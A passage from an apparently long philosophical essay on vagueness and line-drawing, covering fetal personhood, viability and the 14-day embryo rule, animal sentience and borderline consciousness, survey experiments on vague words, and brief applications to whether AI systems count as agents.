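Tooley answers the charge of arbitrariness by settling the moral principle before looking for the line. He uses "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life, and argues that only a being with the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences can have that right. He reasons that a right protects something its holder can want, and a being with no idea of itself as lasting through time cannot want to go on living. It is then up to psychologists to find out when that idea first appears.

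He accepted a consequence that most people find intolerable, that newborn babies have no right to life. He proposed permitting infanticide for a period such as a week after birth, and would revise the period once psychologists knew more. By his own standard, the week is a stipulated line. He placed it well inside what he took to be the clear cases, so its exact length mattered little to him. But self-awareness presumably also grows by degrees, so psychologists could narrow the range without finding an exact day.

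Tooley used a thought experiment to answer the objection that a fetus will become self-aware if left alone. He imagined an injection that could give kittens the minds of adult humans. He argued that killing a kitten instead of injecting it would be no worse than killing a kitten is now. Killing a kitten that somebody had injected by accident would also be no worse, he argued, if its mind had not yet developed. He concluded that the potential to become self-aware gives no right to life. His argument depends on the principle that stopping such a process is morally no different from declining to start it, which many philosophers deny.

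People who accept the same criterion can also disagree about the facts. Tracie Martin (2000) follows Tooley in defining persons by their mental states, but argues from empirical evidence that fetuses have the relevant states by 24 weeks of gestation, months before the point where Tooley draws the line.

Warren's criteria for personhood are consciousness (especially the capacity to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate about indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. She doesn't insist that a person have all of them, or that any one is necessary. To defend abortion she needs only the claim that a being with none of the five is not a person. She can therefore avoid drawing an arbitrary line and leave the boundary of "person" vague, as long as the fetus falls clearly outside it. She adds that, by the same test, people should be prepared to recognise self-aware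 robots or computers as persons if anyone ever builds them.

It is hard to say whether a late fetus falls clearly outside the category of persons. Warren grants that it can apparently feel pain and may have a rudimentary consciousness, yet she considers it less like a person than the average fish. In a 1982 postscript explaining why infanticide is nearly always wrong, she describes newborns as very close to being persons and third-trimester fetuses as "highly personlike". These judgements are hard to reconcile, and her list of criteria for personhood has no weights for deciding between them. McBrayer notes that if an infant counts as a person by her standards, a nine-month fetus almost certainly does too. He also cites Stephen Schwarz's objection that such tests include only those currently functioning as persons and leave out adults in a coma or a deep sleep.

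Jane English (1975), in *Abortion and The Concept Of A Person*, thought that less depends on whether a fetus is a person than either side of the abortion debate supposes. Killing a person is sometimes justified, as in self-defence, and we may not treat a being however we please just because it is not a person, since torturing an animal for no reason is wrong. The course notes *English on abortion* summarise her view of "person" as a cluster concept, with the fetus in its "penumbral region", where only some of the features that usually go together are present.

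Gradualists reject the assumption that moral status arrives all at once. Warren moves toward this view when she suggests that a being's right to life grows stronger the more it resembles a person. L. W. Sumner developed a fuller view around 1980, in which moral standing rests on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, and emerges gradually during the middle months of pregnancy. *A Moral Vindication of Roe v. Wade* presents a related "accrual" view, on which a fetus gains moral value as it develops. On this view, an early abortion needs little justification and a late one needs a great deal.

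Gradualism is the most direct answer to the demand for a difference between neighbouring stages. It holds that a small difference in development brings a small difference in status, and that the small differences add up. It also meets the challenge, made in a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, that people who accept early abortion but reject infanticide must explain the difference. Gradualism differs from degree theories of vagueness, which allow a sentence to be partly true. A gradualist can hold that it is completely true that a fetus has a certain, partial moral status.

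Gradualists still have two problems. First, a pregnancy either continues or ends, so a law has to turn a gradual rise in moral status into a yes or no. Second, equality among adults is hard to explain if status follows mental development, because adults differ in that too. Gradualists usually reply that status stops rising once a being has enough of the relevant capacities, which brings back a threshold, though a blurred one. Noonan saw the older Christian position as a refusal to discriminate among human beings by their varying potentialities, and a rule that gives equal status from conception avoids the problem about equality.

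One can also defend a line by what changes when a being crosses it, regardless of the being's inner state. Warren later argued in *The Moral Significance of Birth* that birth matters because it changes an infant's biological and social relationships. After birth, other people can care for the child without using its mother's body.

### Viability in American law

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the United States Supreme Court drew a disputed line at viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. States could not ban abortion before that point but could afterwards, except where the woman's life or health required an abortion. The Court declined to decide when life begins. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, had first put the line at the end of the third month. He told his colleagues in a memorandum that this was arbitrary, but that viability or any other point was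 perhaps equally arbitrary. In the published opinion, the Court justified viability by saying that the fetus can then presumably live a meaningful life outside the womb.

Noonan and Wertheimer had already raised the main objections to drawing the line at viability. Viability depends on medical equipment as well as on the fetus, and better incubators could in principle move it back to conception. Noonan added that dependence continues after viability, since a child of one or even five will die if nobody looks after it.

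Several justices later took up the same points. Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in 1983 that *Roe* was "on a collision course with itself", because survival outside the womb was becoming possible earlier in pregnancy. In 1986 Byron White used the continuity argument, claiming that no non-arbitrary line separates a fetus from a child or even an adult. John Paul Stevens gave a gradualist reply, arguing that the state's interest in protecting a fetus grows day by day as the fetus becomes more able to feel, survive and react.

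In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), O'Connor joined Anthony Kennedy and David Souter in keeping viability as the line. They wrote that legislatures may draw lines that look arbitrary without justifying them, but that courts may not. They justified viability as the point when a second life can exist independently, and they thought no other line was more workable. By 1992 viability had moved from about 28 weeks to 23 or 24. They held that medical progress could change when viability occurred without weakening the reason for choosing it.

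The Court abandoned the viability line in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), a case about Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks. Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, asked how a fetus near a large American hospital could have a moral status that an identical fetus in a remote part of a poor country lacks. He added that viability is a probability doctors estimate from several factors, and that *Roe* never explained why a state's interest in the fetus should become compelling only at viability. Chief Justice John Roberts also wanted to drop the viability line, but would have kept a right to a reasonable opportunity to end a pregnancy. The majority answered that he had no principled basis for that standard either. The three dissenting justices defended the existing law as a balance between a woman's freedom and the state's interest in fetal life.

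Alito's point about location is strong if viability is supposed to mark when a fetus acquires moral status. It has less force against viability as a rule for settling a conflict between two parties, because whether others can take over the care of the fetus affects what the state may ask of the woman. The *Casey* justices mixed the two ideas, which left their line open to his objection. The majority in *Dobbs* took no position on when a fetus gains the rights of a born child. They left the choice to elected legislatures, which then drew lines at various points from the beginning of pregnancy to viability.

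### Fourteen days

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this law in 1990, and many other countries adopted the same limit. The committee's biological reason was that the primitive streak, a thickening that marks the future body's main axis, appears at about 15 days, and an embryo rarely splits into twins after that. But the committee acknowledged that development is continuous and that no single stage is clearly the one where research must stop. It chose a definite limit because the public needed to know that there was one. Warnock later defended using a number because everyone can count to fourteen.

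For three decades the limit barely affected research, because researchers couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited research, and recommended public discussion and case-by-case review where national law allows it. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit, which only Parliament can enact. Supporters of an extension want to study the third and fourth weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects originate.

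Critics can say that the slope was slippery after all, since the 14-day limit on embryo research came under pressure as soon as it began to prevent research. Yet the limit held for more than thirty years, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought a line might hold even when there is no significant difference between the cases on either side of it. Supporters of a 28-day limit also need a reason other than the small difference between day 14 and day 15, because the same reasoning would justify going past day 28. The limit has also become harder to apply, because scientists can now assemble stem cells into structures that resemble embryos. These structures form without fertilisation, so there is no day of fertilisation to count from.

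### One premise, several conclusions

People on different sides of this debate have drawn incompatible conclusions from the same claim, that any line in a continuous development is arbitrary. Thomson's opponents inferred that the line must go at conception. Blackmun suggested in his memorandum that one point is about as good as another. Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller, whom McBrayer criticises, concluded that "person" is too vague to use in the moral argument over abortion. The claim doesn't favour any of these conclusions over the others, so each depends on a further premise that needs its own defence.

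McBrayer replies to Kerckhove and Waller mainly with examples of other vague words. "Abuse" is vague, because no exact number of cruel remarks turns a harsh parent into an abusive one, but it still describes conduct that is wrong. "Reckless driving" and "self-defence" are also vague, and by Kerckhove and Waller's reasoning people would have to give them up too.

Some disputes over where to draw a line are not about borderline cases, though. Wertheimer denied that a fetus is a borderline person in the way that a virus is a borderline living thing. Biologists can leave the virus unclassified and carry on with their work, but anyone deciding about an abortion has to act. Committed people on both sides of the debate also feel little hesitation, and each side finds the other's view baffling, although they may agree on every fact of embryology. They disagree about what makes a being a person, and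 a more exact line would not settle that.

Keith Tidman's *When Is a Heap Not a Heap?* (2023) compares three gradual changes: the growth of a fetus, the decline of a patient with dementia and the development of artificial intelligence. He observes that in each case people must ask which features matter as well as how many are present. The abortion debate suggests settling which features matter before counting them. Tooley and Martin could argue about dates because they had agreed on what to look for. Noonan and Warren had not, so they would still have disagreed with a complete record of the pregnancy.

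## The same argument about animals and consciousness

People who debate the moral status of animals agree more often about which features matter than people who debate abortion do. Many in the animal debate hold, as Sumner did about fetuses, that a being's interests count if it is sentient. They still have to work out which animals are sentient, and whether that question always has a definite answer.

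### Continuity between humans and other animals

In the seventeenth century René Descartes drew a sharp distinction between humans, who have minds, and animals, which he compared to machines. Charles Darwin did much to discredit this distinction. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind".

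The biologist Richard Dawkins later illustrated the point in his essay *Gaps in the Mind* (1993). He imagines a woman on a beach holding her mother's hand, her mother holding her own mother's hand, and so on inland. With a yard for each person, the line reaches the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees within about 300 miles. Another line leads from that ancestor, through a different daughter, to a living chimpanzee. Every mother in both lines belonged to the same species as her daughter. Humans and chimpanzees seem sharply separated only because all the intermediates are dead.

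Like the heap argument, the argument from continuity can be made in either direction. In an 1874 lecture on whether animals are automata, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought it unlikely that anything as complex as consciousness had appeared suddenly in humans, and concluded that other animals have it too. He also argued that if animals are automata whose feelings do not cause their movements, then so are humans. The mathematician William Clifford went further, concluding that even an amoeba must have something of the same nature as our consciousness, only far simpler.

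Jeremy Bentham argued for the moral status of animals decades before Darwin's theory, and without relying on small steps. In a footnote to a book published in 1789, he considered several traits people might use to draw the line, including the number of legs, the hairiness of the skin and the power of speech. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog reasons better than a month-old baby. He thought the right question was "Can they suffer?"

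Bentham's question doesn't settle how much each animal counts, and his successors have disagreed about it. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), argued for equal consideration of interests. A pig's pain matters as much as a person's if it is equally strong and lasts as long, though a pig has no interest in voting and may lose less by dying than someone with plans for the next decade. Singer also needs a sentience threshold, because on his view a being that can't feel anything has no interests to consider. In the first edition he suggested drawing the line somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster. He later advised against eating oysters too, because nobody can be confident that they feel pain or that they don't.

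Other philosophers think that moral status itself comes in degrees. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), argues that a person's suffering counts for more than an equal amount of suffering in a mouse, because the person has more developed mental capacities. Like gradualism about the fetus, his view has difficulty accounting for equality among humans. Kagan responds that workable moral rules would sort beings into a few broad levels and ignore finer differences. This brings back dividing lines, which people would have to stipulate.

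Darwin's continuity is compatible with all of these positions. It counts against the claim that only humans have anything like a mind, but it doesn't establish that suffering is what matters, or that equal suffering matters equally. Those premises need a separate defence, as Tooley's and Warren's criteria did. The sentience threshold raises a further problem, because many philosophers think that consciousness, unlike most properties, cannot have a grey zone.

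### Four answers

This dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, usually explained by saying that there is "something it is like" to have an experience. In *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, Perkins objects that, in the ordinary sense of the words, there is something it is like to be under a very strong anaesthetic, since it is like being in a dreamless sleep, yet the patient is not conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel prefers to define the term by examples. Seeing a colour, feeling a pinch and having a thought in the front of one's mind are conscious. The processes that keep someone balanced while walking are not, and neither is knowledge that she isn't currently recalling.

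Schwitzgebel sets out four possible answers to the question of which beings are conscious:

- Nothing is conscious, because the concept of consciousness is too confused to apply to anything. This is eliminativism.
- Everything is conscious, including plants, computers and single electrons. This is panpsychism.
- Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them. One species of toad might have just enough of what it takes, and a nearly identical species slightly too little.
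- Some things are definitely conscious and some are definitely not, but others fall in between, so that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are conscious.

These answers cover all the possibilities, and Schwitzgebel defends the last by arguing against the others. Eliminativism and panpsychism are hard to believe, and he thinks they mostly postpone the choice between a sharp line and a grey zone. An eliminativist who rejects the philosophers' concept of consciousness will probably still want some scientific word for what waking people have and stones lack, and the same question arises about where that word applies. A panpsychist who thinks single electrons are conscious must also say which groups of electrons are conscious. If every group is conscious, however scattered, each particle in a person's body belongs to roughly 10^(10^79) conscious beings. A panpsychist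 who finds this absurd has to separate the conscious groups from the others, with either a sharp line or a grey zone.

Schwitzgebel argues that there is a grey zone because the basis of consciousness comes in degrees. On one leading family of theories, information in the brain becomes conscious when it is available to enough other processes, such as memory, speech and planning. These theories have no exact minimum for the number of processes or for how long the information must be available. Other theories tie consciousness to flexible learning, and flexibility also varies by degree, both between species and as an individual grows up. Whichever theory is right, a being would be conscious if it had enough of some quantity, and "enough" is usually vague.

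Epistemicists will say that "conscious", like "bald", has a hidden exact cut-off. Schwitzgebel suggests they ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green", whose boundary nobody can find, or more like "in its lowest energy state", which has no borderline cases when applied to a hydrogen electron (setting aside some complications of quantum physics).

### Against a perfectly sharp transition

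A graded basis can still produce a sudden change. A rope can break under one more gram, and water cools gradually and then freezes. Consciousness might likewise appear suddenly once its basis passes some critical amount. Neuroscientists have reported abrupt transitions of roughly this kind, and Schwitzgebel accepts that they may be typical. He denies only that every transition is perfectly sharp.

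He starts by noting that freezing and snapping take time, so anyone who looks closely enough will find water that is partly frozen. If borderline consciousness is impossible even for a millisecond, then the change to consciousness must be sharper than any ordinary change in the brain that could produce it.

Schwitzgebel also points out that when water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that people can suddenly cut a block out of it or stand a coin on it. If consciousness arrived in a comparable way, we should expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change together. Waking up is somewhat like this, but it isn't the start of consciousness, because people are conscious while they dream. People also report dreams from several stages of sleep, and under anaesthesia different brain networks can change at different times. Among animals, Schwitzgebel finds roughly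 a continuum of capacities, not one group with all the signs of consciousness and another with none. There is also no known moment in fetal or infant development when everything changes at once.

A defender of the sharp line can reply that consciousness switches on abruptly while everything else changes slowly. The evidence doesn't refute this, but the reply separates consciousness from the brain processes that were supposed to explain it, and from the behaviour and reports that people use to detect it. It also makes consciousness seem unimportant, since its sudden arrival would make almost no difference to what a creature thinks or does.

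Another possibility is that the sharp change is tiny. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, though it buys almost nothing, and the simplest conscious animal might likewise have only a minimal experience. Schwitzgebel thinks it is hard to find an animal whose experience would be that simple. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious, its experience is probably richer than a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. To find something simple enough, we may have to attribute consciousness to things like thermostats, which is nearly panpsychism.

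### A light that is on or off

Many people nevertheless feel that borderline consciousness makes no sense. They compare consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. A groggy person's experiences are dim and confused, but she is definitely having them. On this view, consciousness can come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary.

Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if the concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then common versions of the main theories of consciousness are false. Some of these theories identify consciousness with a complex physical state or with a complex functional role, meaning the part a state plays in a larger system. Others hold that consciousness is something non-physical that accompanies such a state. A complex state or role has borderline cases, so if consciousness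 has none, it can't match any of them exactly.

Antony has also argued that the concept of a conscious state is sharp. To conceive of borderline baldness, we imagine a series of men with fewer and fewer hairs. He thinks that no comparable series exists for conscious states. If we vary something experiential, such as the richness of a point of view, every member of the series is already conscious. If we vary something physical, such as the number of active brain cells, we assume a theory of what consciousness is, which the concept doesn't contain.

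Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He starts from the claim that every borderline case of a vague word has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline, which he calls a positive characterisation. For example, "178 centimetres" is a positive characterisation of a borderline case of "tall" in a roomful of ordinary European men. Describing a man only as a borderline case of "tall" doesn't count, because it doesn't show why he is borderline.

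Simon then uses the philosophers' idea of a zombie, an imaginary being that matches a person in every physical detail but has no experience. If zombies are conceivable, even a complete physical description of a creature can't show a competent speaker that it isn't a zombie, so it can't show that the creature is a borderline case of consciousness either. A description in terms of experience can't do so, since anything that has an experience is already conscious. Simon concludes that if zombies are conceivable and every borderline case has a positive characterisation, "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases. If he is right, fish, fetuses and people in vegetative states are probably not borderline cases. He notes that this matters for their moral status, which many think depends on whether they are conscious.

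In *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2021) accepts that we can't imagine borderline consciousness from the inside, but he doesn't think this is evidence against it. When we try to imagine the experience of a garden snail that is only borderline conscious, we imagine either some experience, and so a definitely conscious snail, or none, and so a snail that isn't conscious. We can't imagine what a borderline state is like because, by definition, there is nothing definite that it is like. He compares this to looking through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. Borderline bald people wouldn't be visible through it, but that wouldn't prove that they don't exist.

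He adds that a concept can be useful before anyone understands its boundaries. People in 1500 might have thought that gold shades into lead and that life has a sharp edge, but they could still talk about gold and living things. Antony and Simon may therefore have found a limit in our present concept of consciousness rather than a fact about consciousness itself. This reply is strong against the argument from imagination but weaker against someone who believes for other reasons that consciousness isn't physical, because Schwitzgebel's case for the grey zone assumes that consciousness depends on ordinary brain processes. Perkins argues that physicalists can allow borderline consciousness but that strong forms of dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different, cannot.

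Besides vagueness of degree, another source of doubt is which property the word "consciousness" refers to. David Papineau has argued that this is unsettled, and that the word could refer to a particular kind of brain activity or to a more general pattern that other materials could also produce. Schwitzgebel doubts this because he thinks the examples pick out one obvious property, and *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), by Antony, also rejects Papineau's argument. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued in 2022 that on one common form of physicalism the word might refer either to something found only in mammalian brains or to something much more widespread. Birds, fish and octopuses would then have indeterminate moral status, and no study of their brains would change that.

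### Consciousness in basic particles

Michael Tye once accepted that consciousness is vague, but he changed his view in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021). He begins with a paradox. Consciousness seems to be physical, and nearly everything physical above the level of basic particles has blurred boundaries, so consciousness should too. Yet he can find no borderline case of it. Someone waking up groggy is definitely having an experience, even though its content is unclear. A tone fading into silence isn't a borderline case because the listener can hear the silence.

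Tye's solution is to split consciousness into two elements. One is a basic property, either present or absent, that belongs to quarks and other fundamental particles. It has no content of its own, so a quark with this property doesn't see or feel anything in particular. The other is representation, as when a brain state represents something red. A creature is conscious when its representations are ready to guide action and thought, and the basic property then passes from the particles to the representations. Rocks have the particles but no such representations, so they are not conscious. Since the basic property was there from the start, it didn't have to appear during evolution.

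In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau argues that Tye's solution has the same fault Tye finds in his rivals. Tye rejects ordinary physicalism because any exact line between conscious and unconscious arrangements of matter would be arbitrary. But in his own theory the basic property passes to the whole only when the parts have the right arrangement, and Tye admits it can be vague whether they do. It would be just as arbitrary for the property to pass to the whole in one borderline case and not in another.

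In a comment beneath Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), P. D. Magnus raises a different difficulty, a heap argument of the kind that Tye introduced the basic property to avoid. Magnus imagines that particles from deep space, which lack the basic property, gradually replace the electrons in a person's body. Replacing one or two would surely not make her unconscious, but the effect of replacing a thousand, or all of them, seems less clear. Tye could answer that a single particle with the property is enough for consciousness, but Schwitzgebel finds that solution inelegant.

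Papineau thinks Tye should have accepted that consciousness is vague. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life depended on a vital force that was either present or absent. Biologists dropped the vital force and now readily accept viruses as borderline cases. Our feeling that consciousness must have a sharp boundary might similarly be left over from a belief in a non-physical mind. Tye objects that changing our concept of consciousness in a similar way would mean experience never existed, which is absurd. Papineau replies that it would mean only that people had been wrong about what experience is.

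He also explains why borderline cases are so hard to imagine. Imagining an experience from the inside means entering a state that resembles it, so trying this with a borderline experience would at best produce a borderline act of imagination. Borderline cases are easier to imagine from the outside. If consciousness consists in having representations that guide action, then a creature whose representations only partly guide its action is a borderline case, and we can imagine one by thinking about such a creature.

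Tye's own words support part of this criticism. He calls our failure to conceive of borderline cases only prima facie evidence that consciousness is sharp, so other considerations could outweigh it. Schwitzgebel points out that a physicalist has strong reason to look for another explanation of this failure before adding a new property to physics.

### Agency without an inner light

Papineau writes that if Tye accepted vagueness, marginal cases of consciousness would be no more troubling than marginal cases of behaviour or intelligence. He assumes those are not very troubling. If people define agency by what a system can do, it belongs with behaviour and intelligence, and they can judge a case without imagining what it is like to be the system.

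Agency differs from consciousness on Simon's own test. M500, in the row of imaginary AI systems, plans a whole trip but asks before it pays for anything. A competent speaker can see from that description exactly why someone might hesitate to call M500 an agent, so it is a positive characterisation of a borderline case. Simon says his argument relies on a special feature of consciousness, which is that no rules connect physical descriptions with words for experience. Plenty of rules connect physical descriptions with the word "agent". A zombie version of M1000 would still rent the premises and hire the mechanics, so it would be an agent on the functional definition even though it felt nothing.

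People may wrongly apply the image of the light to agency and insist that a program either has goals or doesn't, as if some hidden fact behind its behaviour settled the question. They may also notice that agency emerges gradually and wrongly infer that consciousness must too. Antony and Simon would deny that conclusion, and Schwitzgebel would defend it only with further premises about the brain.

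Some philosophers think that genuine agency requires conscious intentions. On that definition, the dispute about consciousness also applies to AI agency, and there could be a sharp boundary that no performance test reveals. The boundary would matter for what people owe to an AI system, but much less for the first critical try, since a system that could defeat humanity would be equally dangerous with or without experiences.

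Partial consciousness may also be easier to imagine in a machine than in a person. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that engineers could build an AI system in which information is available to some processes but not others. On a theory that equates consciousness with wide availability of information, such a system might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. He adds that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis allows borderline cases, and agency plainly has such a basis.

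The freezing comparison can still be useful for agency. If there were a sharp transition between two neighbouring AI models, researchers could expect many abilities to change together, as many properties of water do when it freezes. They could observe this change, unlike an onset of consciousness that left behaviour the same.

### Crabs, octopuses and the law

Officials have to write rules about killing crabs before philosophers agree about consciousness, and Birch has proposed a precautionary way to do it. In a 2017 paper on animal sentience, he suggested that good evidence of one credible sign of sentience in one species should be enough to bring its whole order, such as the order that contains crabs and lobsters, under animal welfare law. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would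 be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough about the being to design and assess precautions. He recommends that panels of citizens then decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk.

In 2021 Birch led a team that reviewed more than 300 scientific studies for the British government. The team looked for eight signs of sentience, with a focus on pain:

- receptors that respond to harmful stimuli
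- brain regions that combine information from different senses
- nerve pathways that connect the receptors to those regions
- responses to harm that change under painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents
- trade-offs in which the animal weighs a threat against a reward
- protection of an injured part of the body, for example by guarding or rubbing it
- learning to associate harm with a neutral signal, or learning new ways to avoid it
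- signs that an injured animal values a painkiller, such as choosing a place where it received one

For each group of animals, the team stated how confident it was that each sign was present. High confidence in seven or more signs counted as very strong evidence of sentience, in five or six as strong, and in three or four as substantial. Octopuses had seven and true crabs had five. Evidence for some other groups, including some shrimps, was weaker, but the team thought this was partly because scientists had studied them less. It recommended protecting all cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and all decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps).

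The government accepted the recommendation. Its bill had covered only vertebrates, but the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers non-human vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect these animals' welfare. The Act doesn't itself ban any particular practice, including boiling lobsters alive.

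Edgar Walters, a neuroscientist who studies pain in invertebrates, has argued that strong claims about feeling require stronger evidence than the eight signs, since nervous systems can detect injury and learn from it without any conscious pain. Even humans pull a hand back from a hot stove before they feel pain. Ben Diggles and other fisheries scientists argued in 2024 that this line of research sets its standard of proof too low and could impose large costs on fishing and fish farming. Supporters reply that the purpose is to avoid serious harm in cases of doubt, and that no one can be certain what even mammals feel.

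The scoring also counts every sign equally, although a preference for painkillers seems much better evidence of pain than merely having receptors. Some signs tend to occur together, so finding both adds less evidence than finding two independent signs. Any single score for agency would face the same problem of weights. The bands also have exact edges, so one more sign can turn "substantial" evidence into "strong".

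The evidence on insects makes the choice of line look harder to defend. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, including Birch, applied the same eight signs to insects and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six, one more than true crabs had. The Act doesn't cover insects. A critic can fairly object that it treats animals with similar evidence of sentience differently, and this objection doesn't depend on the vagueness of "sentient". Excluding insects might still be defensible, because protecting them would cost far more and little is known about what their welfare requires, but those reasons concern the rule's consequences, not insects' minds. Ministers can add further invertebrates by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament.

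## Experiments on how people sort a gradual series

Birch's team scored each group of animals against a fixed list of signs. More often, people just look at a case and decide whether a word fits it. Philosophers and psychologists have tested how people do this along a gradual series, mostly with heights, distances and colours. Their results are relevant to AI because many people will judge AI agency the same way, one new system at a time.

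### Agreement at the ends, disagreement in the middle

*The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier, 2011) describes a 1999 experiment in which Nicolao Bonini and colleagues asked 652 students at Italian universities to draw the line for "tall". Some students gave the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height at which it is false. In the first trial the average answers were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, leaving an 11 cm gap where neither applies. Another trial asked simply when a man is "tall" or "not tall", and the gap was 21 cm.

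Bonini's team attributed the gap to ignorance. They think the students assume that "tall" has an exact boundary, don't know where it is, and would rather leave a doubtful man out than misdescribe him. Alxatib and Pelletier think the gap is in the meaning of the word. The averages fit both explanations, but they count against a simple glut theory, which holds that borderline men are both tall and not tall. If that were true, the lowest height for "tall" should have been below the highest height for "not tall".

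Alxatib and Pelletier then ran their own experiment with 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University in Canada. The students looked at a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging from 5′4″ to 6′6″ but not arranged by height. For each man, they marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". Each student got the statements in a different random order.

They agreed almost completely about the extremes. Only 1.3% called the shortest man tall, and 98.7% called the tallest man tall. They split over the man in the middle, who was 5′11″ (180 cm):

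| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

If "tall" is a sharp word, the same students should accept "he is tall" and reject "he is not tall", so the first two rows should mirror each other. But 46% accepted the first statement and 67% rejected the second. Many students would rather deny a doubtful description than assert its opposite. The same could happen in a poll about a borderline AI system. The share answering yes to "Is it an agent?" might differ by twenty points from the share answering no to "Is it not an agent?", even if respondents had the same information about the system both times.

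In a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, cited by Égré (2026), people readily called a car a vehicle, but they disagreed about whether an elevator is one, and their own answers were inconsistent. Some of the disagreement between people comes from their circumstances. A sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old have different ideas of who is old, and people's height partly influences whom they call tall.

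A group's answers can change gradually even when each member's answers change abruptly. In 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel proposed using probability to describe how people apply words like "heap". Égré illustrates the idea by supposing that the cut-off for "tall" varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If each person has one such cut-off, the share who call a man tall rises gradually with his height, from about 16% at 175 cm to 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. Similarly, the share of people who call AI systems agents could rise slowly over ten years even if each person's opinion changed suddenly.

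### Accepting a contradiction

Nearly 45% of the students in the line-up experiment accepted "he is tall and not tall", which looks like a plain contradiction of the kind Fine and many other theorists of vagueness reject.

Thirty-four of the 76 students accepted that the man was "tall and not tall", but only three accepted both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" when they judged the statements separately. Sixteen rejected both separate statements. Twenty-two of the 34 who said that the man was both also said that he was neither.

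Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by how people interpret each other in conversation. Listeners normally assume that a speaker means something informative, so they take "he is tall" to mean that he is clearly tall, and they reject it for a man of middling height. They reject "he is not tall" for the same reason. But nobody can be both clearly tall and clearly not tall, so that reading would make "he is tall and not tall" pointless, and listeners switch to a weaker one, on which he is tall by some reasonable standards and not by others. On this account, people who accept the sentence are saying that the man is a borderline case.

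Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, tested a similar sentence with a different series. He showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina a slide with seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. In the first pair the circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed, and in the last they touched. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Some rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". Others rated a shorter version, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", or one of two sentences that said the circle neither was nor wasn't near.

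Seventy-six students, about half, agreed most with the sentence somewhere in the middle of the series and less towards both ends. Only 14 gave every pair the lowest rating, as would someone who thinks that no contradiction is even slightly true. Another 40 gave ratings that only rose or only fell along the series. Ripley suspects that they ignored half of the sentence and rated only whether the circle was near, or only whether it wasn't.

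Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7, and a student's highest rating was most often 7, or full agreement. The highest average rating for any pair was 4.1, barely above the midpoint, but that average combines students whose ratings peaked at different pairs, so it does not show that they were ambivalent.

A contextualist can say that "near" changes its meaning between the two halves of the longer sentence, so the students never accepted a real contradiction. As in Stanley's objection, this is harder to say of the shorter "both is and isn't near the square", because "near" occurs only once, and the ratings for the shorter sentences still peaked in the middle. Ripley, who defends a glut theory, tentatively concludes that two explanations fit the data best, a glut theory and one on which the students were not really accepting a contradiction.

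Neither experiment settles which theory is right, but both suggest that ordinary speakers notice borderline cases and will say so if the available answers let them. Someone who says that a chatbot without tools "is and isn't an agent" need not be confused, and a poll that offers only "yes" and "no" would make her choose one. Adding "can't tell" doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Alxatib and Pelletier point out, some people would use it to mean that they don't know the answer, and others to mean that the truth lies somewhere in between. With AI, people might also choose it because they know too little about the system.

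### The order of the cases

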